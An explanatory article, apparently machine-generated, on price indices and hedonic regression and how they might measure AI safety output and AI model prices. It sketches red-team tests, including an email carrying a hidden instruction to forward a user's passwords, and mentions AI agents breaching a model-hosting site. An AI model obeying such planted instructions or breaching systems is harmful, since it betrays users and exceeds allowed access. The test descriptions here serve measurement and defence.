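# Quality adjustment and hedonic indices for AI safety output

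## What a price index measures and why AI safety output is hard to count

A price index tracks how the price of a fixed set of goods changes over time. Governments use price indices to measure inflation and to estimate how much people bought from records of what they spent. Both uses are harder when goods improve. This year's computer may cost the same as last year's but run twice as fast, and you can't see that improvement from the sticker price alone. Economists therefore correct the price for the change in the product, which is called quality adjustment. A hedonic index makes this correction using a hedonic regression, a statistical fit of product prices to measurable properties such as speed and memory.

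The same problem is harder for AI safety, the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Spending figures are fairly easy to find, but what the money buys has no obvious unit. Finding out whether a dollar buys more safety than it did last year requires a measure of the quantity of safety, and the methods economists developed for computers are a natural place to look for one.

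### Spending, price and quantity

For a single unchanging good, spending equals price times quantity. Ten apples at 20 cents each cost $2, so dividing $2 by 20 cents gives the number of apples. National statisticians usually have records of sales in dollars but no count of the items, so they divide spending by a price index, which economists call a deflator when it is used this way. *Estimating Methods* (2023), a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), gives an example in which spending is $14 in a year when the index is 112, compared with 100 in the reference year. Dividing $14 by 1.12 gives $12.50 worth of goods at reference-year prices, and the remaining $1.50 is inflation.

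With several goods the division needs more thought, because the quantities have no common unit. Statistics Canada's *Price and volume measures* gives the case of cars and kilograms of bananas, which nobody can sensibly add. Statisticians therefore work with relative changes, on a scale that they set to 100 in some arbitrary period, and they need weights to average the changes of unlike goods. Two old formulas supply the weights from what people bought. Write *p* for prices and *q* for quantities, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later:

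$$P_{\text{Laspeyres}} = \frac{\sum p_1 q_0}{\sum p_0 q_0} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{Paasche}} = \frac{\sum p_1 q_1}{\sum p_0 q_1}$$

Étienne Laspeyres's formula compares the cost of the old shopping basket at new and old prices. Hermann Paasche's does the same with the new basket. The two can give very different results, as a fruit example from BEA shows.

| | Price, year 1 | Bought, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Bought, year 2 |
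|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | $0.20 | 10 | $0.25 | 20 |
| Oranges | $0.10 | 30 | $0.20 | 20 |
| Total spent | | $5.00 | | $9.00 |

The old basket of 10 apples and 30 oranges cost $5.00 at old prices and would cost $8.50 at new ones, so the Laspeyres index is 1.70. The new basket of 20 apples and 20 oranges would have cost $6.00 at old prices and costs $9.00 now, so the Paasche index is 1.50. Oranges doubled in price while apples rose by a quarter, and buyers shifted towards apples. The Laspeyres index is higher because the old basket contains more oranges.

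The gap between the two indices matters when we divide spending growth by price growth to estimate quantity growth. Spending rose by a factor of 1.8. From the same receipts, the quantity of fruit grew 20% if deflated by the Paasche index and about 6% if deflated by the Laspeyres index. Since 1996 BEA has used Irving Fisher's compromise, the geometric mean of the two indices, which gives a price rise of about 60% and quantity growth of about 13%. This is a sensible compromise, but the two indices still disagree. The IMF's *Introduction* to a volume on consumer price indices says that experts agree on no single right approach. It also reports that the leading formulas give much the same answer in many situations. The exceptions it gives are sharp price swings and missing prices, and prices are normally missing in AI safety.

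### When the product itself changes

Both formulas assume that an orange in year 2 is the same as an orange in year 1. The Laspeyres index requires the current price of the earlier product, which doesn't exist if shops have stopped selling it. If they sell a successor instead, the difference in price combines a pure price change with a change in what the buyer gets. Statisticians want only the pure price change in the index. They count the rest as a change in quantity, which is why Statistics Canada prefers the word "volume". A driver who switches from 40 litres of regular petrol to 40 litres of high-test has bought the same quantity but a larger volume in this sense.

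In May 2026 research summarised on the blog Conversable Economist, Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey put spending on AI computing power at roughly $250 billion a year. After allowing for more efficient chips and algorithms, they find that the quality-adjusted amount is growing by more than 2,000% a year. The blog cautions that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some point, so the value of AI to them need not have grown nearly that fast.

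There are three main ways to adjust a price index when a product changes. A matched-model index compares only products sold in both periods, so each price change is for an identical item. Production-cost adjustment subtracts the producer's cost of making the improvement from the new price. Hedonic regression uses prices across many models to estimate the value of each characteristic.

Matching works well for standardised goods but poorly for goods that change quickly, because new products enter the comparison late or never. A chapter of an IMF manual on price indices warns that leaving them out biases the index if their prices behave differently from those of the old products. The other methods have their own defects, and the OECD's *Handbook on Hedonic Indexes and Quality Adjustments in Price Indexes* is largely meant to help statisticians choose among them. For computers in the US consumer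 price index, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses an intermediate method. It looks up what manufacturers and price-listing websites charge for individual attributes and adjusts by those amounts. All of these methods start from a price or a production cost.

### What the money for AI safety buys

Spending on AI safety can at least be roughly estimated. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic and other grantmakers, lists eleven funders whose entries total roughly $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder pays another. The totals exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

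The number of grants does not measure how much safety these dollars bought, because grants vary too much in size. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, made 226 grants worth $400 million, an average of about $1.8 million each. The open funding platform Manifund made 234 worth $6 million, an average of about $26,000. Counting grants would rank Manifund's output above Coefficient Giving's, although Manifund spent far less.

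Grantees' output is just as mixed. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, and its work has included investigating how OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That investigation's product is an account of what went wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in computing credits. The research directions it lists include training models to be better at cyber defence than at attack, studying failures of alignment (the attempt to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend), and forecasting risk. The resulting training methods, explanations and forecasts would have little in common.

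AI systems themselves are easier to compare, because testers can give them all the same questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so its scores are comparable across systems and across successive versions of one system. Four properties come up often enough in safety testing to be candidates for an index.

Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended under unusual or hostile inputs. A tester might ask an AI assistant to summarise an inbox in which one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords. The tester would repeat this with a few hundred variants and record how often the assistant follows the hidden instruction.

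A system is honest to the extent that it avoids asserting what it has reason to think false. Honesty differs from accuracy because a model can assert something false without having reason to think it false. So the tester first asks neutral questions to find out how the model normally answers. The tester then gives the model a role in which a falsehood would be convenient, such as selling a product with a known defect, and counts the answers that contradict the earlier ones.

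Refusal accuracy is how well a system declines harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Testers measure it with harmful and harmless requests that look similar, such as a request for help gassing a neighbour and a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix by accident. This gives one error rate for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. Both are needed, because a model that refuses everything makes no errors on the harmful requests.

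Misuse resistance is how hard it is for a determined user to get seriously harmful help from a model. A suitable test gives skilled attackers a week and a budget, and measures how many hours they need to make the model produce, for instance, working instructions for a dangerous pathogen.

These tests yield a share of traps, a count of contradictions, a pair of error rates and a number of hours, none of which has a price. A subscriber pays one monthly fee for the whole model, with no separate charge for honesty. Brookings' *Counting AI*, a proposal for bringing AI into US national statistics, describes the general difficulty with digital services: their quality has many dimensions, they change frequently, and there are few observable transactions to anchor a price.

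### Three things that could count as output

"Safety output" can mean the research people produce, the properties of the systems companies release, or the harm the world avoids. These can change independently of each other.

Suppose a university group finds a way to train assistants to ignore instructions planted in documents, and publishes it. Research output has risen, but every assistant on the market is as easy to trick as before. Six months later one company adopts the method, and the share of planted instructions that its assistant follows falls from 20% to 5%. A released system now has better properties. But if the thieves who plant instructions in emails were targeting a different company's assistant, they steal as much as before and the method has averted no harm. Losses can also fall with no new research and no change to any model, for example if a bank starts telephoning customers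 before large transfers.

Economists who model AI risk have to choose one of these meanings, and their choices differ. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models safety research as a stock of knowledge and measures the stock by the protection it gives. The unit is in effect a halving, because a fixed addition to knowledge halves the monthly chance of catastrophe at a given level of AI capability and pace of development. In the paper's numerical scenario, the danger from the most capable model must fall by a factor of about 57 to meet a safety ceiling, which requires about 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research.

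Nobody can yet observe halvings of hazard. If someone could, the measurement problem would be close to solved, because dollars per halving would be a price. Gan states that no one has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, and takes the scenario's numbers from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Even in the model, safety knowledge and hazard can rise together, because more capable systems are more dangerous before protection. If that unprotected danger quadruples while research supplies one halving, the hazard doubles even though the laboratory has produced a full unit of safety knowledge.

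*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also treats safety research as knowledge that lowers later hazard, and considers the possibility that much safety progress happens without any computing power set aside for it. In that case, extra safety computing adds relatively little, and dividing all the progress by the safety budget would credit the budget with improvements it did not produce. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) instead measures investment by the number of data points that firms collect for safety training, and the result by the reduction in accident costs. There is no agreed rate for converting accident costs into halvings of catastrophic hazard.

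The properties of released systems look like the most promising of the three meanings for an index. A count of research papers is weak evidence of their value. Most people ultimately care about averted harm, but measuring it means estimating accidents that did not happen. Researchers can at least test properties model by model and year by year. These properties also resemble what economists call a characteristic, which is a measurable property of a product, such as a computer's speed, that buyers may value. The drawback is that an index of properties can rise while harm does not fall.

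### Whose valuation

Adding up unlike things requires weights, which market prices provided in the fruit example. An orange counted as half an apple at year 1 prices and four-fifths of an apple at year 2 prices. Any index of safety properties would also contain exchange rates, whether or not its makers wrote them down. Each rate is the amount of one property a system could lose for a given gain in another without changing its total on the index. Someone has to decide, for example, how many points of honesty make up for one hour less of resistance to attackers.

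Economists have argued for decades over how to value quality improvements. Triplett (1982), in *Concepts of Quality in Input and Output Price Measures*, describes two camps. One values an improvement by its worth to the user (user value), so a computer that does more calculations is better whatever it cost to build. The other values it by what the producer spent to make it (resource cost). Market prices reflect both, and in equilibrium the two methods should give similar numbers. Triplett recommends resource cost for measuring an industry's output and user value for measuring the inputs a buyer uses.

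That settles a good deal for computers, but it helps less with the smog controls that the law required on cars, one of Triplett's own examples of a case where the choice visibly changes the statistics. The driver paid for the device, and everyone downwind breathed the cleaner air. Misuse resistance is somewhat similar, because the user who wants a pathogen would pay to be rid of it, and the people it protects may never have bought the product. Anyone designing a safety index therefore has to ask whether robustness, honesty, refusal accuracy and misuse resistance can be added into one quantity, and whose valuation should set their relative weights.

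## How hedonic regression values a changing product

Economists can use market prices to estimate how much one property of a car or computer is worth relative to another. Andrew Court's *Hedonic Price Indexes with Automotive Examples* (1939) gives the example of two versions of a car that differ only in the engine. The one with 20 more horsepower costs $30 more, so each extra horsepower costs the buyer $1.50. Most cars differ in several ways at once, so Court proposed using multiple regression to separate their effects on price.

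### From car prices to the national accounts

Court, who worked for the American carmakers' trade association, complained that the Bureau of Labor Statistics matched cars by brand name alone. Its index for one leading make rose 45% between 1925 and 1935, while list prices for comparable body types of that make fell by 9% to 16%. The cars had also improved. Horsepower went from 20 to 90, top speed doubled to 80 miles per hour, and the 1935 price included about $143 worth of equipment that had cost extra in 1925. Some of the error came from bookkeeping, because the index jumped by 10% or 15% when the catalogue moved items such as the starter and tyres between the basic price and the list of extras.

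Court's regressions used weight, wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and horsepower, and covered pairs of years between 1920 and 1939. With all three held constant, car prices fell by 12.4% a year from 1920 to 1925 and by 7.4% a year from 1930 to 1935, then rose by 2.5% a year from 1937 to 1939. He regarded these regressions as trial runs because the three specifications were only stand-ins for what buyers wanted. Weight in itself is a drawback, so he expected its coefficient to turn negative in a complete analysis.

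Louis Bean, a government agricultural economist, raised two objections in a published reply. He argued first that buyers expect more as cars improve, so the owner of a 1939 car may be no happier with it than the owner of a 1919 car was. That may be true, but a price index only has to track what the same car costs. His second objection has lasted better. Specifications tend to rise and fall together, so it is often impossible to isolate the effect of any one of them. Goodman (1998), in *Andrew Court and the Invention of Hedonic Price Analysis*, reworked Court's analysis and judged that it stands up quite well by modern standards.

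The method became well known only when Griliches (1961), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*, revived it for a committee reviewing US price statistics. He collected list prices for 50 to 103 four-door sedan models in each of nine model years. A few specifications explained roughly 90% of the variation in the logarithm of price. Between 1954 and 1960, the average list price in his sample rose 18.7%, and the official wholesale index for cars rose 19.7%. With specifications held constant, the rise was 2.3%, which he could not distinguish from zero.

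Griliches found that quality improvements accounted for all of the apparent rise in car prices between 1950 and 1960 when valued at the implicit prices of 1950, but for a little over half when valued at those of 1960. This is the same gap as between Laspeyres and Paasche indices, with characteristics such as horsepower and weight in place of goods. Ten extra horsepower added 3.6% to the price of a car in 1950 but only 1.2% in 1960, so the large increase in horsepower over the decade counted for much more at the earlier rate. Griliches thought the method worth pursuing but did not yet recommend it for routine official use.

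Official statisticians were slow to adopt hedonic regression. The first official US hedonic index, for new houses, appeared in 1968, and the second, for computers, nearly twenty years later (Triplett 1991, *Hedonic Methods in Statistical Agency Environments*). BEA developed the computer index with IBM and introduced it in December 1985. Until then, BEA had held its computer price index at 100 (Landefeld and Grimm 2000, *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*), so a million dollars' worth of computers in 1984 counted as the same quantity as a million dollars' worth in 1972.

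The new index fell by 14.0% a year from 1972 to 1984, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *A Revised Picture* (1986). At that rate, a dollar bought about six times as much computing in 1984 as in 1972. Using the new index raised the measured growth of real computer purchases by almost 15 percentage points a year, although businesses had spent the same amount of money. It also raised the growth of all business equipment investment, measured in 1972 prices, by 4.8 points a year.

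The same revision nevertheless lowered growth of the whole economy from 2.7% to 2.5% a year, because BEA also switched from valuing output at 1972 prices to 1982 prices. Computers were much cheaper by 1982, so the rapid growth in their number and power counted for less. The switch took 0.4 points off annual growth and had a larger effect on the total than the new computer index did. The other statistical changes together added back 0.2 points.

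Hedonic adjustment had a modest effect on measured total output even during the computer boom of the 1990s. From 1995 to 1999, the average price buyers paid for a personal computer fell by about 7.7% a year, while BEA's hedonic index fell by 33.3% a year. Landefeld and Grimm, writing in BEA's journal, calculate that this difference added at most a quarter of a percentage point to annual economic growth.

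### The time-dummy regression

The simplest hedonic index comes straight out of one regression, which pools the prices from two periods. For computers that differ only in speed, it is

$$\ln p_{it} = \alpha + \beta \ln s_i + \delta D_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the price of machine $i$ in year $t$, and $s_i$ is its speed. The constant $\alpha$ is the log price of a machine of speed 1 in the first year. The coefficient $\beta$ is the implicit price of speed. Price and speed are both in logarithms, so a $\beta$ of 0.5 means that a machine that is 1% faster costs about 0.5% more. $D_t$ is a dummy variable, equal to 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, so $\delta$ is the change in log price between the years for a machine of the same speed. The last term, $\varepsilon_{it}$, is the part of the log price that speed and year don't explain. Each additional characteristic adds its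 own $\beta$ to the equation. The price index for the second year, relative to the first, is $e^{\delta}$.

Suppose a market has two computers on sale each year. In year 1, a machine of speed 1 costs $1,000 and a machine of speed 4 costs $2,000. By year 2 neither is on sale, and new machines of speed 4 and speed 16 sell for $1,000 and $2,000. The price at constant speed has halved, because a buyer who wanted speed 4 paid $2,000 in year 1 and pays $1,000 in year 2. The average price doesn't show this drop because it is $1,500 in both years, and a matched-model index can't be calculated because no model was on sale in both years.

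The regression gives the same answer. In each year a machine four times as fast costs twice as much, so $\beta = \ln 2 / \ln 4 = 0.5$. The constant is $\ln 1000$, from the speed 1 machine. At speed 4 the log price falls by $\ln 2$, so $\delta = -0.693$ and $e^{\delta} = 0.5$. In dollars, the fitted equations are

$$p = 1000\sqrt{s} \;\text{ in year 1} \qquad\qquad p = 500\sqrt{s} \;\text{ in year 2}$$

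and they reproduce all four prices exactly. If the shop sells one of each machine every year, its takings are $3,000 both times. Dividing the second year's takings by 0.5 gives $6,000 at year 1 prices, so the volume of computing sold has doubled.

The fit is exact because the example uses the logarithm of speed. Griliches used the logarithm of price but left horsepower and weight in ordinary units. If we leave speed in ordinary units too, no single coefficient fits both years, and the regression gives a price fall of about 40% instead of 50%. Economic theory doesn't determine which form is correct. Triplett describes the choice as purely empirical, so researchers have to try several forms and see which fits.

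Analysts also have to decide how much weight to give each model. An ordinary regression gives a rarely sold luxury car the same weight as the best-selling Chevrolet. Court suggested entering each model once for every car sold, or weighting by the logarithm of sales so that a few popular makes would not dominate. Griliches left his models unweighted, and noted that his index therefore overrepresented medium and high-priced cars.

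### Filling in missing prices

Hedonic imputation estimates what an absent product would have cost and puts that price into an ordinary index formula. The economist fits a separate regression for each year and uses it to estimate that year's missing prices. The results for the two-year example follow.

| Speed | Year 1 price | Year 2 price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $500 (imputed) |
| 4 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
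| 16 | $4,000 (imputed) | $2,000 |

The year 1 machines cost $3,000 when new and would cost $1,500 in year 2, so the Laspeyres index is 0.5. The year 2 machines cost $3,000 and would have cost $6,000 in year 1, so the Paasche index is also 0.5. The two indices are equal because the relation between speed and price has the same slope in both years.

Both imputed prices lie outside the range of machines on sale at the time, and such estimates can go badly wrong. Suppose again that the economist uses ordinary units of speed. In year 1 three extra units doubled the price, so a machine of speed 16 would have cost $32,000. The Paasche index then shows a price fall of 91%, while the Laspeyres index shows a fall of 39%. Both versions of the regression give the same prices for the speed 4 machine, which has real prices in both years, so their results differ only because of the prices they impute to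 machines that nobody could have bought.

Imputation can leave most of an existing index unchanged. Triplett argues that hedonic methods never required statistical agencies to replace their usual calculations with a regression, though the agencies long believed they did. The index that BEA built with IBM used actual prices for computers on sale in both periods and imputed only the missing prices. Some economists prefer "full imputation", which replaces even observed prices with estimates, so that errors in the regression affect continuing and departing products alike. Mixing real and estimated prices could bias the comparison.

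The time-dummy regression has a different weakness. It assumes that implicit prices stay the same throughout, which is reasonable for two neighbouring years but much less so for ten, as the falling price of horsepower shows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics overview *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* describes the trade-off in choosing how many years to pool. Pooling many years gives a larger sample, but the earliest and latest computers in it may have little in common. Running the regression on adjacent periods avoids that problem but leaves fewer prices to work with.

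A rolling window lets the implicit prices change gradually without revising published figures. A statistician might fit the regression to the latest 13 months of prices and publish the index. A month later, the statistician drops the oldest month, adds the newest, refits the regression and adds only the newest month's change to the published series. The risk is chain drift, in which an index made of many short links fails to return to its starting level even when prices do. One remedy is an expanding window, which adds new months without dropping old ones. Diewert and Shimizu (2026), in *Scanner Data, Product Churn and Quality Adjustment*, applied a version of it to 24 months of Japanese laptop sales.

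### What an implicit price means

In the year 1 market, the fitted curve rises by about $250 per unit of speed around speed 4. Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, worked out when this slope equals the value of an extra unit of speed to computer buyers, and when it equals the cost of making it.

In Rosen's model, many sellers compete and buyers choose from a continuous range of products. Someone who buys a speed 4 machine could have paid slightly more for a slightly faster one. Since they didn't, a little more speed was worth no more than $250 a unit to them. They could also have saved money on a slightly slower machine, so the last bit of speed was worth at least that much. The same reasoning applies to the seller's costs. For the machine this buyer and seller trade, the implicit price equals both the buyer's valuation of a little more speed and the seller's cost of supplying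 it, so user value and resource cost agree for small changes.

The price difference may not match a buyer's valuation when the change in speed is large, or match what other buyers would pay. The buyer of the speed 1 machine could have had three more units of speed for another $1,000 and turned them down. Each point on the price curve reflects a different pairing of buyer and seller, and the curve depends on how many buyers of each type there are. If many video editors entered the market, the price of fast machines might rise even if no existing buyer's tastes had changed. A hedonic regression recovers the price curve, but working out what a particular group of buyers wants requires further evidence.

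Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, considers markets with fewer sellers, where a product's price is its cost plus a markup that depends on which rival products are close substitutes. Suppose one firm makes a light laptop with a slow chip. It costs $600 to make and sells for $1,000 because nothing else is as easy to carry. Ten other firms make heavier laptops with fast chips, and each laptop costs $700 to make and sells for $800. A regression can associate extra speed with a lower price here even if every buyer prefers the faster chip, especially if there are too few other laptops to separate the effect of speed from that of weight.

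Coefficients can also change when a new competitor arrives, even if tastes and production costs stay the same. Pakes therefore favours refitting the regression every period. For the same reason, an unexpected sign doesn't prove that an economist has made a mistake. Griliches found that cars with V-8 engines sold for about 4% less than six-cylinder cars with the same specifications, although a V-8 cost about $100 more than a six. Hardly any six-cylinder cars had as much horsepower as the V-8s, so the negative coefficient meant that high horsepower was cheaper to get from a V-8 than extrapolating from the sixes would predict.

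Pakes argues that we can trust the index even if the coefficients measure neither tastes nor costs, because it needs only the price of the whole product. Suppose a speed 4 computer costs $2,000 in year 1 and the same speed costs $1,000 in year 2. Someone who bought one in year 1 could lose $1,000 of income and still buy an equivalent computer and everything else they bought before, assuming other prices are unchanged. They might do even better by choosing a different computer at the new prices. So their cost of living falls by at least $1,000, and the hedonic Laspeyres index is an upper bound on the true change. Similar reasoning makes the hedonic Paasche index a lower bound.

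The argument assumes that the regression gives the right price for a machine the buyer would consider equivalent. If the old computer had a much better keyboard and the data don't include keyboards, the bound may fail. The upper bound can also be loose because it leaves out the gain to someone who always wanted a speed 16 machine and can now buy one.

Even so, Pakes argues that the hedonic index improves on matching. Products that disappear tend to be those whose market value has fallen, so a matched-model index leaves out many of the largest price falls. In Pakes's data on personal computers, the hedonic index fell steeply every year, while the matched-model indices showed no fall on average. But matching can perform better than this. Landefeld and Grimm cite work by Ana Aizcorbe, Carol Corrado and Mark Doms, who matched desktop computers quarter by quarter from 1994 to 1998 and weighted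 them by current sales. Their matched index fell by 30.6% a year and their hedonic index by 31.0%. Old models were often still on sale when their successors arrived, and shops had to cut the old models' prices to sell them. A matched index built from frequent data on prices and sales can therefore adjust for much of the change in quality, provided that old and new products overlap for long enough.

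### Conditions the method needs

A hedonic index needs many varieties with separate prices. The two-year example has four prices and three unknowns, which leaves only one price to check the fit. Adding memory as a second characteristic would leave none. Griliches had at least 50 models a year and still struggled to get stable coefficients.

The data must also include the characteristics that affect the price. Griliches had no convenient figures for fuel economy, handling, durability or styling. When an unmeasured characteristic improves and the price rises with it, the time-dummy regression puts the increase into the period effect, where it looks like inflation. In *Hedonic Price Indexes with Unobserved Product Characteristics, and Application to PC's*, Benkard and Bajari (2003) estimate that a standard hedonic index overstated price growth for desktop computers by about 1.4% a year. When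 they left out the processor's benchmark score, the bias was large, but they could almost eliminate it by inferring the missing characteristic statistically.

Buyers must be able to see the characteristics too. A seller can't charge extra for a quality that customers don't notice, so its implicit price will be close to zero however much it would help them. Court recognized that, under his method, a specification unrelated to price within each period has no effect on the index, even if it improves greatly from year to year. Similarly, improvements in an AI assistant's resistance to planted instructions could have little effect on the index if subscribers can't compare that resistance across products.

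The opposite error is also possible, because buyers sometimes pay for differences that don't exist. Griliches imagines garments that sell for 5% more with one union label and 15% more with three, although laboratory tests find them identical. He would still predict a 10% premium for a garment with two labels. The method, he says, only estimates what the garment would sell for. Whether buyers are right to pay the premium is a separate question that applies to any price.

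Finally, the characteristics must not always move together. Suppose that in our example every machine with four times the speed also has four times the memory. The prices are then fitted perfectly by coefficients of 0.5 on speed and zero on memory, zero on speed and 0.5 on memory, or 0.25 on each. The price index is the same in all three cases, because the regression still predicts the right price for each machine. But if someone brings out a computer with four times the speed and the same memory, the predicted premium is 100% with the first set of coefficients, zero with the second and 41% with the third, and we can't tell from the earlier prices which is right.

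Griliches had this problem with real cars. The correlations between horsepower, weight and length were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. The coefficient on length was large in 1950, shrank through the decade and was slightly negative in 1959. An index can still be usable when coefficients are this unstable, as long as new products keep combining their characteristics in the usual proportions. The instability makes a table of exchange rates unreliable even then, because the table has to give the value of each characteristic separately. Hedonic regression is therefore better at comparing the prices of whole products than at supplying weights for their characteristics.

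### Evidence from large transaction datasets

Court and Griliches worked from list prices, with little information about what people bought. Retailers now record the price and quantity of every sale, so economists can apply hedonic methods to far more products. Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, studied five kinds of product in US sales data from 2014 to 2018: memory cards, headphones, coffee makers, boys' jeans and work footwear. In each group, between 4.5% and 13.5% of items entered or left the market every quarter. A memory card's price typically fell by about half over its time on the market.

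The method uses two regressions, and the second tries to account for characteristics missing from the data. Suppose a coffee maker costs 20% more than its listed features would predict. The first regression measures this premium, which must come from something unlisted, perhaps the design. The second uses the listed features and the premium to predict how the price will change over the next quarter, so it can capture the effect of a design going out of fashion. The economists impute a price change for every item in this way, including items that have just arrived or disappeared. They then average the changes, weighting each item by its share of spending in the two quarters, to get a Törnqvist index.

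For memory cards, the hedonic index showed inflation 3.2 percentage points a year lower than a matched-model index with the same formula. The difference was 2.6 points for headphones, 1.5 for boys' jeans, 0.7 for coffee makers and 0.4 for work footwear. The corrections were largest where the technology was changing fastest, which is roughly what one would expect.

The regressions explained between 62% and 72% of the variation in price levels, but only 13% to 50% of the variation in price changes. The index was still fairly stable. Leaving memory size out of the memory card regression barely changed it, because the unexplained premium carried much of the same information. The omission had a much larger effect with an ordinary regression on price levels.

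Ehrlich and colleagues also tried an approach that needs very little data on product characteristics. It infers quality from demand, so if people start buying more of a product at the same relative price, the product is taken to have become more appealing. This would be convenient for products whose qualities are hard to measure. But the most ambitious version put inflation between 3.2 and 12.4 percentage points a year below a traditional Laspeyres index, compared with 0.9 to 6.2 points for the hedonic index. Its results also changed greatly with the rule for deciding which products count as established, while the hedonic results were much less sensitive to such choices.

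Measuring characteristics by hand is impractical for millions of items. For food, the same project used records from more than 40,000 stores, where most products are described only by a line of abbreviations. A "P" after a number, for example, means "pack" for soft drinks and "ply" for toilet paper. A neural network turned these descriptions into numbers and predicted prices from them. Cafarella, Ehrlich and colleagues report in *Using Machine Learning to Construct Hedonic Price Indices* that this adjustment cut measured food inflation over the whole period from 2007 to 2015 from 5.9% to 2.8%.

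Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, studied clothes that Amazon sold directly to customers. One neural network processed each item's title and description, another processed its photographs, and together they produced about 2,000 numbers for each garment. A third network used these numbers to predict the garment's price. On garments held back from the training data, it explained 80% to 90% of the variation in price.

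Bajari and colleagues' preferred hedonic index for clothing fell by 0.98% a year from 2013 to 2017. A matched-model index from the same sales fell by 3.12% a year, and the official consumer price index for clothing fell by 0.31%. Quality adjustment made the measured price fall smaller for clothing, whereas it made the fall larger for memory cards. Bajari and colleagues suspect that chain drift affects the matched index. Seasonal markdowns may also contribute, because a matched index records the falling price of last winter's coat but not the return to full price when this winter's coat replaces it. Clothing is difficult for hedonic methods too. Boys' jeans were the only product group in which Ehrlich and colleagues found substantial chain drift in their hedonic index.

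The 2,000 numbers have no straightforward meaning, and they can change when the team updates the model. The Amazon model can estimate the price of a red dress very accurately, but it doesn't give an implicit price for the fabric or the stitching, whereas Court could say that another horsepower cost $1.50.

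## Price indices for AI services built on test scores

Computer makers publish the speeds and memory sizes that go into a hedonic index, but AI developers have no comparable figure for capability, meaning how well a model does difficult work. The best public evidence is a scattered set of test scores. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, turned those scores into one number per model and used it in a hedonic regression. This is a useful precedent for safety, which researchers would also have to infer from tests.

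### New models and old prices

Businesses can rent AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to a model and get text back. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. Zhu collected 21,024 prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. Most came from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares AI models. Zhu used list prices because the discounts that large customers negotiate are rarely public.

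A matched-model index works badly in this market. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens in January, and in June its developer releases a much better one for $9. The old model still costs $10, so the index doesn't move in June. From July the index includes the new model, but only compares its price with its own June price. If neither price changes again, the index never falls, even though buyers can now get a better model for less.

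Computer shops in the 1990s cut the prices of old machines once better ones arrived, so frequently comparing the prices of matched models captured most of the improvement in quality. AI providers mostly leave the prices of old models unchanged, so Zhu needed a way to compare models that were never on sale at the same time.

### From test scores to a capability scale

No single test covers every model, because new models get nearly everything right on the older tests and many old models were never tested on the newer ones. Averaging the available scores would be misleading, because a model that scores 90% on an easy test may be weaker than one that scores 50% on a hard test.

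Exam boards face the same problem when pupils sit different papers. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, solves it by estimating the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Zhu's version treats each AI model as a pupil and each benchmark as a question that can earn partial credit:

$$\ln\frac{s_{mk}}{1-s_{mk}} = a_k(\theta_m - d_k) + \varepsilon_{mk}$$

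Here $s_{mk}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $k$, as a share between 0 and 1. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The model's capability is $\theta_m$, and the benchmark's difficulty is $d_k$. The discrimination $a_k$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and $\varepsilon_{mk}$ is the part of the result that the other terms don't explain.

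A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. If the benchmark's discrimination is 1, a model one unit more capable should score about 73%, and a model two units more capable about 88%. If discrimination is 2, a model only one unit more capable should score about 88%.

The result is a latent scale, an underlying quantity inferred from scores on many tests. Zhu fitted it to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks and estimated the capability of 782 models. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Zhu fixed both by assigning a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 to GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science.

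Ten benchmarks, called anchors, connect the older models to the newer ones. Each has at least ten scores from either side of July 2024 and still separates recent models from one another. Zhu fitted the anchors first and held their difficulty and discrimination fixed while estimating everything else. This stops a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale, but it also means that a fault in an anchor affects every model's estimate. The anchors are vulnerable to faults because developers supplied 40% of the anchors' scores, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

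### The fall in prices at constant capability

Zhu runs a time-dummy regression with capability as the only characteristic and refits it in rolling 13-month windows. The implicit price of capability fell over the period. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.2 times as much in the first window and about 1.6 times as much in the last.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs). The 95% interval is wide, from 10% to 59% a year (0.11 to 0.89 in logs). The matched-model indices fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in logs).

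We can see where the hedonic decline comes from by splitting each monthly change in the index into two parts:

$$\delta_t - \delta_{t-1} = \left(\overline{\ln p}_t - \overline{\ln p}_{t-1}\right) - \beta\left(\bar\theta_t - \bar\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

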